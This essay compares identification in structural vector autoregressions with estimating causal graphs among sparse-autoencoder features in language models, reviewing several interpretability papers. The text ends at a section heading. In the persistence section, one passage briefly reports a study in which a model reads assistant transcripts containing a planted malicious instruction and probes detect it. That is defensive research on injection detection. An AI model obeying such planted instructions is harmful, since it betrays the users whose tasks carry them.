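# What the identification debates over structural vector autoregressions teach about inferring causal structure in neural activations

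## Vector autoregressions, language-model features and the identification problem

A vector autoregression is a statistical model of several quantities over time. Each quantity has its own equation, which predicts its present value from the recent past of all of them. Macroeconomists fit such models to series like inflation, unemployment and the interest rate. A structural vector autoregression (SVAR) adds a causal interpretation by attributing the prediction errors to separate unobserved disturbances, called structural shocks, each of which may move several quantities at once. The standard example is a surprise decision by a central bank.

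Effects that take time show up in the order of events, but effects that occur within a single period, such as a quarter, do not, and many different causal accounts of them fit the same data equally well. Economists have argued since 1980 over which outside assumptions they may use to choose among these accounts. They have mostly fixed a causal order in advance, restricted the signs of effects, or relied on shocks that do not follow a normal distribution. Researchers who study the internals of large language models now face the same problem, because they also record many quantities that move together and want to know which cause which.

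### The model and its reduced form

Let y_t be the list of n variables as measured in period t. An SVAR with p lags (p past periods) is the equation

y_t = A_1 y_(t−1) + … + A_p y_(t−p) + H e_t

Each A is an n-by-n matrix. The entry in row i and column j of A_1 is the weight on variable j's value one period ago in predicting variable i now. The vector e_t holds n structural shocks, which are unpredictable from the past and uncorrelated with one another, each with variance 1 by convention. H is the impact matrix, and its entry in row i and column j is how much shock j moves variable i within the same period.

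The A matrices can be estimated by regression. The part of y_t that the past does not predict is u_t = H e_t. Because the shocks are unpredictable, u_t is uncorrelated with every past value on the right-hand side, so ordinary least squares, applied equation by equation, converges to the true coefficients as the sample grows, whatever H is. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Qian point out in *SVAR Identification From Higher Moments* that this does not require the shocks to be normally distributed or to have constant variance. It does assume that the A matrices stay the same throughout the sample.

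The regression residuals estimate u_t, and their variances and covariances form another n by n table, S. The A matrices and S together make up the reduced form, which is enough for most forecasting.

There is a catch in the lag coefficients, though. Economists often write the same model with the within-period effects on the left, as

B_0 y_t = B_1 y_(t−1) + … + B_p y_(t−p) + e_t

In this structural form, B_0 describes how the variables directly affect each other within one period, and B_1 describes their direct effects one period later. *Structural Vector Autoregressions* (Kilian, 2011) derives the reduced form by multiplying both sides by the inverse of B_0, so H is the inverse of B_0 and A_1 is H times B_1. The A_1 estimated by regression therefore combines each direct delayed effect with the effects that follow from it within the period. Regression estimates A_1 correctly, but recovering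 the direct delayed effects from A_1 requires knowing H.

### Why Sims proposed these models

In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Sims (1980) proposed vector autoregressions as an alternative to the models, some with hundreds of equations, that economists then used to analyse policy. To get separate causal equations out of correlated data, the builders of those models assumed that many variables did not belong in many of the equations. Sims called the resulting identification "incredible", because once people act on expectations, nearly any variable they can observe may belong in nearly any equation. In the textbook example, weather shifts the supply of coffee but not the demand, so price changes that follow bad weather trace out the demand curve. Sims objected that buyers who read about a frost in Brazil will stock up before the price rises, so weather affects demand too.

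He also conceded that the same models forecast tolerably well. Forecasting uses only the reduced form, he explained, and false restrictions can even help by cutting the number of coefficients to estimate. He proposed estimating the reduced form directly, with as few restrictions as possible, and treating every variable as something the system must explain. He demonstrated this with six quarterly series (money, real output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices) for the United States and for West Germany. With four lags, each country's model had 144 lag coefficients.

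Then he wanted to describe how each economy responded to a typical surprise, but the surprises in his six equations were correlated. To separate them, he put the variables in an order, with money first and import prices last, and assumed that within the quarter each one could affect only those after it. "There is no unique best way to do this," he wrote. In *Christopher A. Sims and Vector Autoregressions*, Christiano (2012) recalls that users did not at first realize that the ordering was one choice among many, or that it carried economic content.

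### Why the covariance does not determine H

The residual covariance matrix S and the impact matrix H are related by S = HH′, where H′ is H with its rows and columns swapped. H has n² unknown entries, but S provides only n(n+1)/2 distinct numbers because it is symmetric (the covariance of inflation with unemployment equals that of unemployment with inflation). The shortfall is n(n−1)/2. With two variables, there are three known numbers for four unknowns. Sims's six variables provided 21 numbers for 36 unknowns, so he needed 15 more from another source. A longer sample makes the estimate of S more precise but doesn't reduce the shortfall.

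All four impact matrices in this table give the two variables forecast errors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, apart from rounding.

| Rotation | Shock 1 on variable 1 | Shock 1 on variable 2 | Shock 2 on variable 1 | Shock 2 on variable 2 | Causal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.87 | Variable 1 acts on variable 2 |
| −30° | 0.87 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Variable 2 acts on variable 1 |
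| −15° | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.97 | Each acts on the other |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.5 | One shock moves both together, the other drives them apart |

Readers can check any row by hand. A variable's variance is the sum of its squared responses to the two shocks. To get the covariance, multiply the two variables' responses to each shock and add the products. In the last row, each variance is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and the covariance is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

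Each row of the table comes from a rotation by the angle in the left-hand column. A rotation matrix R turns a pair of axes through some angle, and multiplying R by its transpose R′ gives the identity matrix. If we replace H with HR, the implied covariance is (HR)(HR)′ = HRR′H′ = HH′ = S, as before. The rotated shocks, R′e_t, are still uncorrelated with variance 1, so they meet every condition that the original shocks met. This is true for every angle, so the table could have had any number of rows.

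Gambetti's *Structural Vector Autoregressions* gives the general case in the form most software uses. It starts from the Cholesky factor of S, the one matrix with zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it that reproduces S. This is the 0° row in the example. Every other admissible H is the Cholesky factor times an orthogonal matrix, the many-variable version of a rotation (mirror images included). The likelihood, which measures how well a model with normal shocks fits the data, is the same for all of them. Identification then means choosing n(n−1)/2 angles. An economist interested in only one shock needs n−1 restrictions, which fix one column of H.

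If shock 1 is scaled to raise variable 1 by one unit, its effect on variable 2 is 0.5 + 0.87 tan θ, where θ is the chosen angle. This effect can take any real value as θ varies, so the identified set, the collection of values that fit the data and the assumptions equally well, is the whole number line. A researcher who knows only that the correlation is 0.5 has learned nothing about the size or sign of this effect.

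A correlation of 0.5 does rule out a diagonal H, so at least one shock must move both variables. But a correlation of zero does not imply that H is diagonal. Kilian gives the example of a market in which one shock raises the price by 1 and the quantity by 0.5, while another lowers the price by 0.5 and raises the quantity by 1. The two contributions to the covariance cancel, so price and quantity are uncorrelated even though each shock moves both. An analyst who took the zero correlation to mean there was no link would be wrong about every effect in that market.

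### What an impulse response is for

Economists want H because they need it to compute impulse responses. An impulse response is the difference between a variable's path after one structural shock and its path without the shock. H gives the response in the first period, and the lag matrices determine how that response continues in later periods.

Suppose that regression on the two-variable example has also found the lag coefficients. Each variable keeps half of its value from one period to the next, and variable 2 also gains 0.4 times variable 1's previous value. If variable 1 acts on variable 2 within the period (the 0° row), a single occurrence of shock 1 puts variable 2 0.5 above its no-shock value in that period, 0.65 above it one period later and 0.53 above it two periods later. If variable 2 instead acts on variable 1 within the period (the −30° row), the same shock leaves variable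 2 unchanged at first and about 0.35 higher in each of the next two periods. Both cases have the same lag coefficients and fit the data equally well.

Macroeconomists have long used these paths. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Empirical Macroeconomics* (2011), the background paper to the economics prize that Sims shared with Thomas Sargent, credits the method with the finding that a surprise change in monetary policy moves some variables at once and others only slowly, in a hump-shaped path. Christiano describes how economists then chose features of their theoretical models, such as prices that adjust slowly, to reproduce those humps. A mistake in H would therefore affect the design of those models too.

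Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, show with real data how much an assumption about H can change the answer. Using quarterly American figures for inflation, unemployment and the federal funds rate from 1960 to 2000, they estimated the effects of a surprise rise of one percentage point in that interest rate. To isolate the surprise, they had to assume a rule by which the central bank normally sets the rate. Under a rule that responds to the past year's inflation and unemployment, unemployment rose by about 0.2 points and inflation eventually fell by about 0.3, with most of the effect in the third year. Under a rule that responds to forecasts for the coming year, unemployment rose by 0.5 points within a year, and inflation was 0.5 points lower after six years. The same reduced form therefore implies a mild slowdown under the first rule and a sharp recession under the second.

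What the data determine is easily confused with what an assumption adds. In Stock and Watson's case, the data determine the reduced form, and more data would pin it down further. The assumption makes the difference between the mild slowdown and the sharp recession. Even if an estimate has narrow error bands and is the same in every subsample, its sign can still depend on the assumption. Only an argument for the assumption, or evidence from outside the model, helps to justify that sign.

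### Transformers, features and patching

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. In GPT-2 Small, an early model that researchers still use for its convenient size, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from the same and earlier positions, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

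Information in such a model moves only upward through the layers and forward along the text. Engineers also have the computation graph, a complete record of which quantities the network calculates from which others, while economists have no comparable record for an economy.

However, the computation graph covers individual numbers, which seldom mean much on their own. A single unit in the network may respond to French text, legal citations and a certain kind of punctuation. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A feature is a direction or unit that researchers take to represent one concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and the methods for recovering features.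 The most important point for a causal graph is that researchers have to estimate features because they can't observe them directly.

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It works in two steps, which *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applies to the residual stream. For an activation x, the encoder computes the feature activations

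z = φ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

where W_enc is a matrix, the b terms are constant offsets, and φ is a function that sets most entries of the result to zero. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x as W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all these numbers so that the rebuilt vector stays close to the original while few features are active.

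The dictionaries are large. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) uses one with 24,576 features for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small at a single layer. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses one with about 16,400 features for the 2,304 dimensions of the residual stream in Google's Gemma-2-2b. A related device, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. Researchers can therefore trace influence from feature to feature through the MLP, as *DifFRACT* (2026) does in an image generator.

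It is still unclear how far to trust the features. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions have barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They also describe SAEs that split one feature of the network into several. Economists at least agree on what the unemployment rate is, whereas the list of variables in a language model is itself an estimate, which can be wrong before anyone asks which variables cause which.

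Researchers can patch a language model, which means replacing or changing an activation in the middle of a run and measuring what changes downstream. Macroeconomists mostly lack an equivalent. To test a set of features, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* subtracts their decoder contributions from the residual stream at each token position. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) groups features from several layers into a directed graph, sets the features of one group to zero during the run, and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after. For most of the concepts it tested, only a few groups had a substantial effect. This is experimental evidence that those groups matter for the output, but it does not test the individual arrows inside a group.

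### Feature graphs as vector autoregressions

In a feature graph, the nodes are features and the arrows are claimed causal effects. Patching every pair among thousands of features takes a lot of compute, so researchers might instead estimate the graph from recorded activations alone. That problem closely resembles the one in economics, with token positions in place of quarters and features at some layer in place of inflation and unemployment.

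Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, write this model down explicitly. With z_t for the feature activations at token t, their equation is

z_t = B_1 z_(t−1) + B_2 z_(t−2) + … + M z_t + ε_t

The B matrices hold effects from earlier tokens, M holds effects between features at the same token, and ε_t is noise. Moving M z_t to the left side gives the structural form of an SVAR, where B_0 is the identity matrix minus M. They fitted it to activations from Pythia-160m, a small open model, with lags of up to 20 tokens and, in their main examples, 3,072 features. The results include a lagged effect from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that tend to follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81, and a same-token effect from a feature for part of a legal citation to a feature for a fuller part, with a coefficient of 0.23.

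Some independent evidence supports the lagged part of the model. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the signal along a feature's direction fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones, and that earlier feature activations help reconstruct later hidden states. So the past carries predictive information, which a regression on lags needs. It is less clear that the same lag coefficients hold throughout a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) estimates the number of dimensions that activations effectively occupy and finds that it rises steadily with position in the text. The coefficients could still be constant, but this rise is a reason to check before using the same ones for the tenth token and the thousandth.

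The rotation argument applies directly to the same-token half. With 3,072 features, the covariance supplies about 4.7 million too few numbers to determine the impact matrix. Song and colleagues drop the normally distributed noise used in earlier work because a normal distribution with equal variances looks the same after any rotation. They instead assume a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and require M to be sparse and free of loops. The direction of the arrow between the two citation features therefore depends on those assumptions. They defend the arrows found in Pythia mainly on the grounds that these match familiar patterns in language. That is fair evidence that the features are related, but much weaker evidence of direction, since an arrow from the fuller citation to the shorter one would look just as natural.

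Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, use no lags. They averaged the residual stream at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium over all the tokens of a prompt, trained an SAE with 256 features on the averages, and kept the 64 features that were active most often. They then fitted a matrix W of arrow weights that predicts each feature from the others, with a penalty on loops. The resulting graphs have 226 to 260 arrows. To check the graphs, they set a feature to zero and measured the change in the features its arrows point to. The ratio of the change for well-connected features to the change for random ones averaged 5.65, against 1.03 when the features were chosen at random.

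That check takes place inside the fitted equation, whereas patching would require changing an activation in GPT-2 and running the model onward. The ratio shows that features with many fitted arrows have larger fitted effects than random features, many of which, as Meherab and colleagues acknowledge, have no outgoing arrows. A graph with its arrows pointing the wrong way could also pass this check.

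In the two-variable example, a ban on loops reduces the infinitely many rotations to two, 0° and −30°, which correspond to variable 1 acting on variable 2 and the reverse. Meherab and colleagues choose between graphs largely by squared prediction error. If variable 1 comes first, the unexplained variance is 1 for variable 1 and 0.75 for variable 2, a total of 1.75. If variable 2 comes first, the total is also 1.75. But if variable 1 is recorded in units half as large, its variance becomes 4. Putting variable 1 first then leaves 4 + 0.75 = 4.75 unexplained, and putting variable 2 first leaves 1 + 3 = 4, so the procedure picks the arrow from variable 2 to variable 1. If the units of variable 2 are halved instead, it picks the opposite arrow. For SAE features the units are partly a convention, because halving a feature's activation and doubling its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction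 unchanged.

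## Simultaneous and lagged effects inside a transformer

Song and colleagues split the effects among a language model's features into a same-token matrix M and lagged matrices B, much as economists separate effects within a quarter from later ones. In economics, "within a quarter" mostly means "too fast for quarterly data to show the delay". For example, a central bank raises its rate, commercial banks reprice their loans over the next few days, and a shop owner orders less stock by the end of the month, but quarterly data put all of this in one row. Whether "same token" means something similar depends on the order in which a transformer computes its activations.

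### How long periods hide short lags

Suppose that a one-unit increase in x changes y by b one day later, with no same-day effect, and that both series otherwise vary at random from day to day. An economist adds up each series over periods of k days. Every daily value of x except the last in a period affects y within that period, and the last affects y on the first day of the next. A regression of total y on the present and previous totals of x therefore gives a same-period effect of b(k−1)/k and a lagged effect of b/k. The effect is entirely lagged in daily data, but 80% of it appears simultaneous in totals for five-day weeks, and about 99% in totals for 90-day quarters.

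Aggregation can also create loops. Suppose x and y each affect the other a day later. Neither affects the other within the same day, so the daily data require no assumption about which comes first within a period. In the quarterly totals, each affects the other within the same quarter, so putting either one first is wrong.

Misiakos and Püschel (2025), in *SpinSVAR*, explain same-period effects in general as effects that occur faster than the data are sampled. In the stock market, for example, they expect most links between daily share prices to fall within the same day because traders react to news almost immediately.

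Temporal aggregation can distort even the sign of an estimate. In theory, a surprise rise in interest rates lowers inflation, yet some estimates show inflation rising. In *Temporal Aggregation Bias and Monetary Policy Transmission*, Jacobson, Matthes and Walker (2025) measured how daily inflation responds to several kinds of monetary surprise and found that the response can agree with the theory. Where inflation moved the wrong way, aggregating the data to a lower frequency made the movement much more prominent. They reproduced this in two artificial economies, where aggregation magnifies a brief wrong-signed response. In an earlier version, Jacobson, Matthes and Walker (2022) attribute the bias to a mismatch in information between the people whose behaviour makes up the data and the econometrician who studies it.

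Finer data would help, but nobody measures national output every day. A researcher with a language model's weights, by contrast, can record every intermediate quantity the model computes.

### The order of computation

Write x_l(t) for the residual-stream vector at token position t after layer l. Each layer computes

x_l(t) = x_(l−1)(t) + F_l(x_(l−1)(1), …, x_(l−1)(t))

where F_l stands for whatever the attention and the MLP of layer l add. Everything on the right comes from layer l−1. The vector at layer 8, position 11 depends on layer 7 at positions 1 to 11, and it does not depend on layer 8 at position 10 or anywhere else. When a model processes a text that already exists, the software in fact computes each layer for all positions in parallel, which would be impossible if one position needed another's result from the same layer.

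An SAE feature at layer 8, position 11 is a function of only the activation vector at that layer and position. So within a single pass through the network, no feature affects another at its own layer, whether at the same position or a later one. Information can move to later positions, but only by also moving up at least one layer.

Suppose that a researcher changes the vector at layer 8, position 10. This is where the change can turn up:

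| Place | In an existing text | In text the model is writing |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, position 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Layer 9, position 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Layer 8, position 11 | No | Only if the next token changes |
| Layer 7, position 11 | No | Only if the next token changes |
| Any layer, position 9 | No | No |

The columns differ because of sampling. When a model generates text, its last layer at position 10 produces probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one and feeds it into the bottom of the network at position 11. A change at layer 8 can therefore alter the chosen token and, through it, layer 8 at the next position. The change can affect layer 8 at later positions only through the chosen tokens, so if those stay the same, layer 8 stays exactly the same at every later position.

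"Same layer" here means that the features are read at the same point. GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP within each layer, so a feature read between the two can affect a feature read after the MLP.

Therefore, when a researcher fits the equation with B and M to one layer's activations on existing text, none of its arrows correspond to edges in the computation graph. The lagged arrows in B and the same-token arrows in M all connect activations within that layer, and the graph has no within-layer edges.

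### Where within-layer edges come from

When an SVAR shows effects between features in the same layer, the source is often a common cause in the layer below. Suppose a quantity a at layer 7 feeds two features at layer 8, f = a + u and g = a + v, where a, u and v are independent and each has variance 0.5. Then f and g each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, as in the rotation example. An SVAR that puts f first will estimate that f raises g by 0.5 per unit, and one that puts g first will estimate the reverse. The true effect is zero in both directions, and no rotation gives the right answer, because three independent sources drive two variables.

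A within-layer edge can also reflect a real effect between earlier layers. Suppose layer 3 represents the name of a month, layer 5 uses it to infer that the text is partway through a full date, and the residual stream carries both features to layer 8. A model fitted at layer 8 may then contain an edge from the month to the date. Erasing the month at layer 3 would change the date feature at layer 8, but erasing it at layer 8 would not. Layers here correspond to the days within an economist's quarter, and the edge at layer 8 summarizes an effect that happened earlier in the forward pass. The summary might be useful, but anyone who can record layer 8 can also record layers 3 and 5 and see the effect where it happens.

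Averaging over tokens adds a second kind of aggregation. Meherab and colleagues averaged activations over a whole prompt before fitting their concept graphs, so one token's effect on the next was folded into a single row of data, just as a quarterly total can combine a cause in one month with its effect in the next.

### Prediction without a path

Lagged arrows can legitimately describe forecasting, which needs no path inside a layer. Under the definition of causality that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969, x causes y if past values of x improve a forecast of y that already uses the past values of y and of the other recorded variables. Economists test this by checking whether the lags of x have non-zero coefficients in the equation for y. The definition does not cover what would happen if somebody changed x. For example, barometer readings help to forecast storms, but moving the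 needle does not prevent a storm.

In this sense, one feature can easily cause another at the same layer. A feature for nationality adjectives at position 10 helps forecast a noun feature at position 11 because English speakers put nouns after adjectives. The writer of an existing document chose both words before the network processed either.

Granger causality is always relative to the information the forecaster already has. A transformer computes every feature at positions 1 to 10 from the tokens at those positions, so a perfect forecaster with those tokens would gain nothing from any feature at any layer. Features therefore Granger-cause one another only for a forecaster with less information or less skill, such as a linear regression on the features of a single layer. A strong lagged coefficient in that regression partly reflects the information it omits or the relationships it cannot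 fit.

### A temporal model of Pythia's features

Song and colleagues learn the features and the arrows together. They assume the activation vector at one layer is a linear mixture of hidden concepts, x_t = A z_t, and that the concepts follow the equation with B and M. A linear encoder estimates z_t from x_t, and a linear decoder rebuilds x_t. The noise ε_t is the part of z_t that B and M don't explain.

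Training minimises, on average over the text,

(squared reconstruction error) + α‖ε_t‖ + β(‖B_1‖ + ‖B_2‖ + … + ‖M‖)

where double bars stand for the sum of absolute values. The middle term is the Laplace loss. A Laplace density falls off exponentially with absolute distance from zero, so making the noise likely under it means making the absolute values small. The last term pushes most arrows towards zero.

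The Pythia-160m experiment used α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and 50 million training tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. It required switching off the shuffling that SAE software normally applies to activations, because shuffling destroys the order of the tokens. The published graph uses only the largest of the 20 lagged coefficients for each pair of features, so it shows that one concept leads another but not how far ahead.

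Song and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. In a system of three variables, their estimates of B and M closely matched the known matrices. They then ran it on systems with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, using 50 million samples each, and the recovered variables had a mean correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. This is a real advance in scale, since a more general nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. However, the correlation measures only how well the method recovers the variables, and they show that it recovers the causal links between variables only in the three-variable system. The artificial data also had Laplace noise and as many observed dimensions as hidden variables, so they suited the method better than Pythia does.

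Song and colleagues next ran a test on real text with an obvious pattern. They picked the pair of features that fired on the pattern but not in contrasting text, then divided the lagged coefficient between them by the standard deviation of all the entries in B. For comparison, they trained ordinary SAEs and regressed the features on their own past values, which economists would call a reduced-form vector autoregression.

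| Text | Pattern | Score of Song and colleagues | Score of SAE plus regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | "APPEALS", later "AFFIRMED" | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML | Encoding label, later tags | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | Forwarding marks, later "Subject" or "Thanks" | 2.66 | 0.74 |

An appendix gives 20.02 against 2.39 for what seems to be the same kind of comparison, which is still a wide gap. But sparsity alone can produce high scores. If one entry of B in a thousand equals 1 and the rest equal 0, the standard deviation is about 0.032 and each nonzero entry scores about 32. The penalty on B pushes it towards this kind of sparsity, and the baseline regression, as Song and colleagues describe it, has no such penalty. A score of 20 is therefore decent evidence that the link from "appeals" to "affirmed" survived the penalty, but poor evidence that the method estimates the link's strength or direction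 twenty or forty times better than a regression would.

In the Pythia results with 3,072 features, the largest lagged coefficient among the main examples is 0.99, from a feature for formal and official words such as "senate" to one for verbs like "deny" and "order". The coefficient from the same formal-word feature to one for adjectives such as "continuous" is 0.74. Same-token coefficients are smaller. The coefficient from a feature for signs of code formatting to one for the formatted content is 0.16, and the coefficient from a month feature to a full-date feature is 0.02, far below the 0.23 between the two citation features.

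The labels on these nodes call for some caution. Across examples, feature 2592 appears as a place name in court documents, "research", "magazine" and the programming word "module". Feature 1657 stands for formal words like "senate" in one example and for tags such as "!DOCTYPE" in another. Song and colleagues warn that interpretations may vary from case to case. If one node means several things, though, an arrow into it can be correct in legal text but meaningless in code.

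### What the theorem covers

The guarantee behind the method comes from Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*. They asked when someone can recover hidden variables and the causal graph among them from a time series without intervening. Their running example is human motion, where the hidden variables are joint positions, and they point out that intervening on someone's knee in mid-stride is almost impossible. Intervening on a language model's activations is easy, so the main reason to accept their assumptions is much weaker here.

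They assume that the observations are an invertible function of equally many hidden variables. Given their past, the hidden variables must have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere, and the past must change that density in sufficiently many different ways. The links must also be sparse, which in the version Song and colleagues use means that no variable may have a neighbour that also links to all of the variable's other neighbours. These conditions identify the variables and which of them are linked.

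To find the direction of same-time arrows, we must also assume that linked variables have different lagged causes. Suppose, for example, that an earlier variable p acts on f and has no direct effect on g. If f acts on g, then p and g become independent once we hold f fixed, since all of p's influence on g runs through f. If g acts on f, then p and g are separate causes of f, and holding f fixed makes them dependent. We can tell these cases apart from the data if f and g have no hidden common cause. In a transformer, two features at the same layer and position come from the same vectors in the layer below, so they usually have hidden common causes.

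The theorem does not cover the 3,072-feature dictionary. Pythia-160m has 768 dimensions, and a linear map from 3,072 numbers to 768 cannot be invertible, since a 2,304-dimensional family of feature vectors produces each activation. Song and colleagues argue in a footnote that the map still counts as invertible when the features are sparse, citing work on sparse dictionaries. This is reasonable, because only one sparse combination may reproduce a given vector. But sparse here means exactly zero at most tokens, and such a variable has no smooth density, so the sparsity used to justify the invertibility assumption violates the smoothness assumption. They also trained a 768-feature dictionary, which has the right dimensions, but took their main examples from the larger one.

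If the noise really follows the Laplace distribution that the loss is based on, the theorem of Li and colleagues doesn't apply at any dictionary size, including 768 features. Its variability assumption requires many linearly independent vectors built from the second and third derivatives of the log density. In a linear model with Laplace noise, the log density is piecewise linear, so those derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and vectors of zeros are never linearly independent. The success on artificial data must have another explanation, probably the separate theory of linear models with non-normal shocks, which Misiakos and Püschel use to prove that their own model is identifiable when the variables are observed.

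### Whether M is free of loops

Song and colleagues assume in their theory that the same-token arrows form no loops. In the three-variable test, they enforced this by making M triangular, so each variable could act only on those after it. They describe no such constraint for Pythia.

M needs some constraint, because if it were completely free, setting it to the identity matrix and B to zero would eliminate the noise and incur only the sparsity penalty. If only M's diagonal were fixed at zero, the Laplace loss would amount to a separate regression of each feature on all the others, and two correlated features would tend to get arrows in both directions. *SpinSVAR* penalizes such pairs by including the logarithm of the determinant of I − M in its likelihood, and Misiakos and Püschel add an explicit penalty on loops. The loss stated by Song and colleagues has neither term. If M is triangular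 with a zero diagonal, the determinant is always 1, so omitting its logarithm doesn't change the loss.

The printed results suggest that M was triangular. All eight same-token arrows that Song and colleagues list for Pythia run from a higher-numbered feature to a lower-numbered one. If numbering were unrelated to direction, eight independent arrows would have about a 1 in 128 chance of all running in the same numerical direction, whether up or down.

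A triangular M is not necessarily arbitrary. The encoder learns its features together with M, so training can in principle place each concept in a position where the constraint lets its arrows point the right way. It may not do so from a random start. Song and colleagues ran three random seeds, so one could match the features across runs and check whether the arrows between them keep their direction. They also fitted the equation to 2,034 features from a ready-made dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Those features were already numbered before anyone estimated M, so a triangular constraint would have fixed the direction of every same-token arrow according to an arbitrary numbering.

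### Arrows in text and arrows in the network

Song and colleagues present their equation mainly as a model of how concepts evolve in text. The meaning of earlier tokens influences later ones, several concepts together shape each token, and the activations reflect this. The arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed" then describes a pattern in court documents that Pythia represents. This reading seems roughly right, and it is useful to know which patterns a model has learned.

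It is also testable. Arrows about text should improve forecasts on held-out documents, weaken in a corpus where the pattern is rare, and reappear in a different network trained on similar text. Many should even show up in simple counts of which words follow which. The comparison of legal and non-legal text is a start, although Song and colleagues used it to select the features, not to re-estimate the arrows.

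Their conclusion goes further and describes "information flow pathways during text generation", which the experiments don't support. The activations came from existing documents, so Pythia generated no text, and Song and colleagues did not patch any edges. Their closest experiment to a manipulation compared activations for word pairs such as "king" and "queen", which tests whether the features track concepts, not whether the arrows between them are correct. An arrow between two features at one layer cannot describe the network's circuitry, because the network has no such connection. The month and the full date may well interact somewhere in Pythia, but a fit to one layer cannot show where.

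### Persistence across tokens

If a lagged arrow can reflect the text, the network's handling of context, or both, it helps to know how long features last and why. Several groups measured this in 2025 and 2026.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* defines a feature's signal as the amount by which the hidden state's alignment with the feature's direction exceeds its average. Persistence is the signal some tokens later divided by the signal at the tokens where the feature is active. A persistence of 1 means the signal is intact, and 0 means the alignment has returned to average. The signal decays more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled control documents, which combine intact sentences from different sources. Because the control keeps sentences intact, the slower decay reflects continuity across sentences and not just grammar within them.

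The same work then trains an SAE in which each feature has a memory:

h_t = λ h_(t−1) + (1 − λ) a_t

Here a_t is the feature's activation at the current token and λ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. With a λ of 0.5, the memory halves at every token, and with 0.999 it halves about every 690 tokens. Most features were fast, and a small fraction were slow. Fast features fired relatively often on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. The slowest 1% of features carried nearly as much information about the current subject of a text as features the researchers picked using subject labels.

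In SVAR terms, this model has one lag and a diagonal B, since each feature depends on its own past and not on any other feature's. The memory is part of the autoencoder, whereas information persists in the network because attention in the layers below repeatedly copies it from earlier positions.

One experiment does include an intervention. The researchers had Gemma-2-2b read records of another model's work as an assistant, some of which contained a planted malicious instruction. A simple classifier trained at the end of the suspect passage could still detect the instruction from slow features up to 350 tokens later, but by then its accuracy on fast features had fallen towards chance. The researchers then asked Gemma whether an attack had occurred and pushed its layer-12 activation along a direction built from slow features. This shifted the answer towards "yes" more than pushes along directions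 from the other dictionaries did. The push affects the output through layers 13 and up, a path that exists in the model's architecture.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, built persistence into training instead. They set aside 20% of the features as "high-level" and added a loss term that rewards similar high-level activations at neighbouring tokens. Their smoothness score takes each active feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's own activations, so lower is smoother. On Pythia-160m, the high-level features scored 0.09 and the rest 0.17. Replacing the new term with a plain penalty on differences raised the high-level score by 0.07, closing most of the gap. The measured persistence thus depends heavily on the training loss, and it may not replicate. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports training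 the same type of SAE on Pythia and getting the opposite ranking, with 0.18 for the high-level features and 0.11 for the others.

Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, including a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin and an article on *Animal Farm*, and found that some features kept firing after the subject had changed. Continuity in the text cannot explain this. They suggest that the model retains earlier context. A good test would be to erase the first passage's activations in the lower layers and check whether these features then stop firing after the subject changes.

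*Priors in Time* measures how much of the variance in a token's activation lies within the span of earlier tokens' activations. With 500 tokens of context, the share reaches 80%. Some of this overlap is due to chance, since 500 arbitrary directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would cover about 22% of the variance, and the paper plots a baseline for comparison. The correlation between activations a fixed number of tokens apart also changes with position in the text. This is a bigger problem for the equation with B and M, because an SVAR with constant coefficients and a constant noise distribution settles into correlations that depend only on the lag. Economists often split the sample when they face the same problem, such as when a central bank changes its policy halfway through. The obvious counterpart here would be to split documents by position.

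*Priors in Time* also proposes splitting each activation into a part predictable from context and a novel part orthogonal to it. The novel part corresponds to the forecast error u_t in a vector autoregression, so it poses the same identification problem.

### Patching an edge known to be zero

Unlike macroeconomists, researchers studying a transformer can use its computation graph to pick an arrow whose true value is known to be zero, then check what the method and the software report for it.

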